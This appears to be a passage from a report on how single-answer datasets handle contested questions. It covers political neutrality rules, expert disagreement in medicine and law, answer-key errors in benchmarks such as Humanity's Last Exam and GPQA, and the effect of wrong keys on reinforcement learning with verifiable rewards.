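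Developers now build instructions on political balance into their products. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted a model that "doesn't favor some views over others", as Poole-Dayan and colleagues report. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for model behaviour, models should describe significant views fairly and not pursue an agenda of their own. In its 2025 bias evaluation, OpenAI looked for faults such as voicing a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. In its own evaluation that year, Anthropic gave Claude matched requests from opposing political positions and checked whether it helped equally with both. Anthropic's constitution for Claude calls for balanced information on contested questions and, by default, no unsolicited opinions on the most heated ones.

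A US executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into those models' answers. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on writing these requirements into contracts. The order applies to federal purchases, but a company that sells the same model to everyone has a reason to follow it for other customers too.

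Meeting one of these rules doesn't guarantee meeting the others. A model that gives both parties equally weak help could pass a test of equal treatment and still score badly on approval. A response with one paragraph for each side could win high approval but cover only two of the six viewpoints on gun control. Stray and colleagues criticise the company evaluations for measuring only a liberal or conservative slant and for not asking people to judge the responses. In their own data, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main liberal–conservative divide.

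A rule can also produce balanced answers when the labels don't record both sides. Suppose a developer trains a model on majority answers alone, then fine-tunes it on examples that give each side a paragraph. The model will present both sides, even though the first dataset discarded one of them. A model trained on every annotator's labels could still refuse to discuss abortion because its developer told it to. Neither a balanced answer nor a refusal is therefore evidence of whether the training data preserved disagreement.

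Contested questions outside the usual party disputes may be more revealing, because developers are less likely to have written rules about them. One of MILLSTONE's 107 issues was whether AI is beneficial for society, and every model answered yes every time. An evaluation of partisan slant could easily miss such agreement. But the models had to choose one of two sides, so the result doesn't show whether they would mention the case against AI if users asked for their thoughts.

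## Unsettled science and disagreement among experts

When an expert rejects the recorded answer to a scientific question, the answer may be wrong, experts may dispute it, or newer evidence may have overturned it. All three cases look the same in a dataset that stores one answer per question, but each needs a different correction.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions, included a question whose answer key was wrong. It concerned a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the key placed the damage in the reticular formation, but the nerve's nucleus is in the midbrain.

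Researchers still dispute why mammoths and many other large mammals died out around the end of the last ice age. Some mainly blame human hunting, and others the changing climate. An answer key that listed "hunting" as the correct answer would present one side of that debate as fact.

Advice about peanuts changed with new evidence. In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents to keep peanuts from children at high risk of allergies until age three. A randomised trial published in 2015 found that giving peanut to high-risk infants greatly reduced peanut allergy, and US guidelines now recommend introducing it early. An answer key written in 2000 to match the expert advice would mislead parents today.

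A builder should replace the wrong answer key, record the dispute about mammoths, and put a date on medical advice. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) partly dealt with changing answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* by telling reviewers to make sure that law questions applied to a stated time, for example by adding "as of 2024".

### How often doctors disagree

Medicine provides much of the evidence on expert disagreement, because hospitals and researchers often ask several doctors to assess the same case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites several such studies. Pathologists examining breast biopsies agreed with a reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time, but only 48% of the time for atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells. In trials of psychiatric diagnoses, kappa for major depression was 0.28. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning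 Evaluations* (2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases in three Spanish hospitals, in which kappa was around 0.5 even though specialists examined tissue samples, the usual standard for a firm diagnosis.

Some of this disagreement reflects inconsistency in individual doctors. In another study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked at the same biopsy twice repeated a diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. If doctors often contradict their own diagnoses, a disagreement between two doctors is weak evidence that they hold different considered views, and may only mean that the slide is hard to read.

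HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, measures a different kind of disagreement. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote criteria for judging a model's responses. To check the automatic grader, OpenAI had physicians decide whether responses met criteria from a set of 34 that several physicians had validated. They were judging responses, for example on whether they gave suitable advice about emergency care, rather than diagnosing patients.

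Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgments and found that at least one physician disagreed with the others in 22.5% of cases. OpenAI reported agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the automatic grader. This range may be lower than the 22.5% figure suggests because of how OpenAI measured agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas give a similar range, 0.57 to 0.73, for a score that counts met and unmet criteria equally.

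Agreement looks weaker after correcting for chance. About 78% of pairs of physicians agreed, but physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. These figures give a kappa of roughly 0.38, a calculation that is not in the paper.

The most useful result for contested questions concerns the source of the uncertainty. In a separate process, physicians had classified many of the users' questions by whether any uncertainty came from missing or ambiguous information, which the user could supply, or from medicine itself:

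| Uncertainty in the user's question | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 13.2% |
| Only from medicine itself | 13.4% |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more often on questions where medical knowledge was uncertain than on questions with no uncertainty. One explanation is that physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree that a response should explain the uncertainty. If so, many experts might accept a balanced key like the one described earlier, even on an unsettled medical question. The study didn't test this explanation, and physicians may have applied different criteria to the three groups of questions.

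Most cases (94.1%) had only two physician grades, and no physician graded the same case twice, so researchers can't separate stable differences of opinion from inconsistency in a physician's own grading. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation in grades to the individual case and treat this as a measure of disagreement. But their model doesn't account for differences in response quality, so the figure includes those too.

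Some dataset builders now keep experts' disagreements. For *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists independently labelled 50 lung cancer cases, and the researchers kept their conflicting labels instead of asking for a consensus. One of the four available labels was "Insufficient Information", so an oncologist could report a gap in the case instead of guessing. The study can't show how often oncologists disagree in ordinary practice, because the researchers chose 30 of the cases from those on which AI systems had disagreed.

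### Scoring a diagnosis that is uncertain

A diagnostic system's measured accuracy depends on how researchers turn several doctors' opinions into the answer counted as correct. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) gives the example of bone marrow cells, which trained pathologists disagree on how to classify. A system that matches 94% of the recorded labels isn't necessarily right about 94% of the cells.

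Stutz and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Evaluating AI Systems under Uncertain Ground Truth* (2023), a study of skin conditions. Dermatologists had looked at photographs and ranked the diagnoses they considered possible. A common way to combine such rankings gives a diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, and so on. Suppose three dermatologists rank a rash like this:

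| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Eczema | Psoriasis |
| 2 | Eczema | Ringworm |
| 3 | Psoriasis | Eczema |

Eczema gets 2.5 points, psoriasis 1.5 and ringworm 0.5, so their shares are 56%, 33% and 11%. The usual evaluation records only eczema as the answer.

Stutz and colleagues instead estimate how much the shares could vary, given that only a few dermatologists saw each photograph. Their method generates many plausible sets of shares and finds the leading diagnosis in each. If eczema leads in 70% of them and psoriasis in 30%, a system scores 0.7 for answering "eczema" and 0.3 for answering "psoriasis", instead of 1 and 0. They found that much of their dataset was uncertain in this way, and that the usual evaluation severely overestimated how well AI systems performed.

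Another way to keep the uncertainty is to use versions of standard performance metrics that accept probabilities as labels, as *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* recommends. A mole with a 70% probability of being melanoma then counts as 0.7 of a positive case and 0.3 of a negative one.

Average accuracy can also hide where a system falls short. Rikhye and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the top three. They separated the cases by how well a panel of three dermatologists agreed. These are the results for one of their two datasets:

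| Agreement in the panel | AI system | Dermatologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three agreed | 82% | 92% |
| Two of three agreed | 75% | 75% |
| All three differed | 63% | 62% |

The AI system did about as well as dermatologists on the difficult cases but clearly worse on the easy ones. When three specialists give three different diagnoses, the recorded answer is itself doubtful, so a low score could come from an incorrect diagnosis or an incorrect answer key. The similar scores on difficult cases therefore don't show that the system handles them as well as an expert should. The pattern was also less regular in the other dataset, where the system scored 72% when all three specialists agreed and 76% when only two did.

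### Split decisions in court

Many courts publish how their judges voted, so they record disagreement among experts more openly than most datasets do. If a court finds by four votes to three that a government violated someone's rights, "violation" is the correct answer to the question of what the court decided, but it is not evidence that the three dissenting judges were wrong about the law.

In *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024), Shanshan Xu and colleagues collected judges' votes from the European Court of Human Rights and trained classifiers to predict case outcomes. The classifiers' confidence showed only limited agreement with the split in the judges' votes.

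The study is useful evidence about classifiers but weak evidence about chatbots, because it doesn't show whether a chatbot trained on court outcomes would leave out the dissenting argument when a user asks about the law. Judges also write opinions explaining both positions, and a language model's pretraining data may include them even if the answer key contains only the outcome.

### Choosing questions on which experts agree

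In 2023, Rein and colleagues introduced GPQA, a widely used benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. An expert writes each question, and two other experts in the same field try to answer it. Three skilled people from other fields also try, with access to the web.

The main set of 448 questions includes only those that at least one of the two experts answered correctly and at least one of the three outsiders got wrong. A stricter set of 198, called Diamond, generally requires both experts to be right and at least two outsiders to be wrong. It also allows some questions that an expert answered wrongly but then recognised the mistake. "Correct" means matching the answer of the person who wrote the question.

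This suits GPQA's purpose of testing knowledge that is hard to look up, but it excludes many questions on which experts disagree. Suppose 60% of a field believes A and 40% believes B, and the writer and both experts are random members of that field. If we ignore the outsiders and the exception, the chance that both experts agree with the writer is 0.6³ + 0.4³, or 28%. The chance that at least one does is 76%.

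The stricter rule therefore removes most evenly disputed questions, while the main rule lets most of them through. Agreement between three people also doesn't show that most of the field agrees with them. Under the stricter rule, about 23% of the disputed questions that remain would have the minority's answer, B, as the key.

GPQA's question writers probably avoid questions about unsettled science, because their instructions call for objective answers. A high GPQA score is no evidence that a model can explain an open scientific debate, just as a high ETHICS score doesn't show how it handles a moral dilemma.

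### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues also asked for HLE questions with an "objectively correct, univocal answer". Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed, and reviewers with graduate degrees checked the submissions. But according to the HLE paper, reviewers didn't have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which develops AI systems for scientific research, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that an AI agent searched the scientific literature for evidence about the answers and that independent experts also took part. FutureHouse concluded that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% were "nuanced", meaning that the verdict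 could depend on the interpretation of the question or the evidence. The Decoder's report, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*, puts the share of contradicted answers at about 29% and says that FutureHouse released a smaller set of checked questions.

The way HLE chose its questions could help explain a high error rate. Contributors could submit a question only if leading language models failed to give the recorded answer. If that answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question passes. As an invented example, suppose 5% of proposed questions have wrong answer keys and all of them pass, while models fail on 15% of the rest. Questions with wrong keys would then make up 26% of those that reach human review. About 19% of all proposed questions would pass, close to the actual 13,000 out of more than 70,000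 recorded attempts.

HLE's organisers responded with their own checks. After two rounds of auditing, each on 300 questions, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. A further review of biology, chemistry and health questions, prompted by FutureHouse's proposal, used several reviewers, let the original authors reply, and produced a figure of about 18%. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question, a rule that Phan and colleagues say is close to FutureHouse's approach.

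They also give reasons why a correct answer might fail an audit. Some questions depend on a contributor's laboratory experience, which may not appear in any publication. Some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the answer with an old paper or basic concept that the others had missed.

A process with several reviewers and a right of reply should catch more of an auditor's mistakes, so 18% is probably the better estimate of how many answers experts reject after discussion. But neither figure separates wrong answers from disputed ones. Phan and colleagues call theirs a "disagreement rate", but it would also count an answer that a reviewer rejected for an arithmetic mistake. FutureHouse compared answers with published papers, and a paper that contradicts an answer might represent only one side of a debate.

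Zhai and colleagues tried to separate these cases by having experts, assisted by language models, check all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The reasons for uncertainty included unresolved disagreement among experts, but also unstated assumptions and a lack of the right expertise on the team.

Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, the reviewers judged 38.2% of the answers wrong and 58.6% right, leaving about 3% uncertain. This suggests that HLE's bad answer keys in these subjects are mostly mistakes rather than live disputes. Among the humanities and social science questions that failed the first check, the reviewers judged fewer than 30% of the answers right and left most of the rest uncertain. These figures are harder to interpret because the team made corrections only in mathematics, the natural sciences,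 medicine and computer science.

Correcting the questions changed the models' scores considerably. GPT-5.2's accuracy on items with a revised question or answer rose from 14% to 52%. Some of this rise may come from the method, since language models suggested some of the corrections the experts considered. Even so, training a model to match the original answer keys would have rewarded many wrong answers.

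### What models say when studies conflict

A good answer to an unsettled scientific question should say that the evidence conflicts and, if possible, why. Systematic reviews, in which researchers collect and assess all the studies on a question, are a useful standard for testing whether models do this. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), Polzak and colleagues gave 24 models the studies behind each of 100 reviews and asked what the evidence showed about a treatment. One possible answer was that the effect was uncertain, so the key could record doubt, much like the "disputed" entry suggested earlier.

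The models tended to be overconfident and, unlike the reviewers, weren't sceptical enough of low-quality studies. Larger models and reasoning models didn't consistently do better. Fine-tuning on medical knowledge reduced accuracy. This fits the idea that learning settled answers can weaken a model's handling of uncertain evidence, but fine-tuning can also damage other abilities, such as reading long documents.

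Models can also overstate the findings of a single study. A typical overstatement changes "the drug reduced pain in these patients" to "the drug reduces pain". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such broad generalisations. Asking for accuracy made the problem worse, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

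These studies show that models often overstate certainty, even when given the evidence. They don't show how often a chatbot chooses a side when an ordinary user asks a question such as why mammoths went extinct. The models in the first study had to choose from a list, and those in the second had to summarise one text, so neither study tested whether a free response would mention a conflict between studies. They also didn't compare the same models before and after training on single answers. The studies therefore provide no direct evidence that the answer key causes one-sided answers on unsettled science.

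### What wrong keys do in RLVR

Researchers have much better evidence about training on keys that are simply wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found a flaw in the data behind some earlier studies suggesting that RLVR works almost as well with incorrect answers as with correct ones. Many of the supposedly wrong answers to mathematics problems were right. Some keys listed only one of several valid answers, and the automatic check sometimes failed to recognise a correct answer in a different format.

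Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data for these reasons, which left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. They used GRPO to train copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on different keys. Accuracy was 8.5% to 10% lower after training on wrong keys than after training on correct ones, depending on the test. Training on wrong keys worked about as well as rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format. Training on random numbers as keys made the model worse than it had been before training.

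Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong keys grew, by 1.5% when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. The wrong keys had come from the model's own mistakes, and the model received much more reward from them than from correct keys. Training therefore reinforced errors the model was already likely to make.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes. They took 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and found errors in 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

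The findings about wrong answer keys can't simply be extended to disputed ones, because the experiments depend on knowing the right answer. Zhu and Kang could measure the damage because they had correct keys for the tests. The people correcting the database queries needed a third person to resolve only two disagreements. The mammoth question has no correct key, so no one can measure whether a model trained to answer "hunting" has become less accurate.

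Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, make the same assumption explicit. They treat every response as truly right or wrong, even if the automatic check makes mistakes. If the check accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones, they replace the observed reward with

(observed reward − f) / (1 − f − m)

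Suppose f is 0.1 and m is 0.2. With the correction, a response that passes earns 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and one that fails earns −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. Right answers pass 80% of the time, so they earn 1 on average. Wrong answers pass 10% of the time, so they earn 0 on average. These averages match the rewards that a perfect check would have given.

Cai and colleagues found that this kind of correction helped in their experiments. Zhu and Kang found that a related correction from the same research didn't help with their wrong answer keys, probably because the errors depended on the question instead of occurring at random. Neither result is much help with a dispute among experts. If 60% of experts believe A and 40% believe B, someone has to decide which group is wrong before applying the formula.

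These tests could also miss the harm from a disputed key. A wrong mathematics key rewards bad reasoning, which lowers scores on other problems. A key that always gives hunting as the cause of the mammoths' extinction can reward sound reasoning from real evidence, so the model might keep its general ability while learning to leave out the evidence about climate. Detecting that would take a controlled comparison like the one outlined earlier, with disputed scientific questions and experts from each side as readers. Neither of these RLVR studies included such a comparison.
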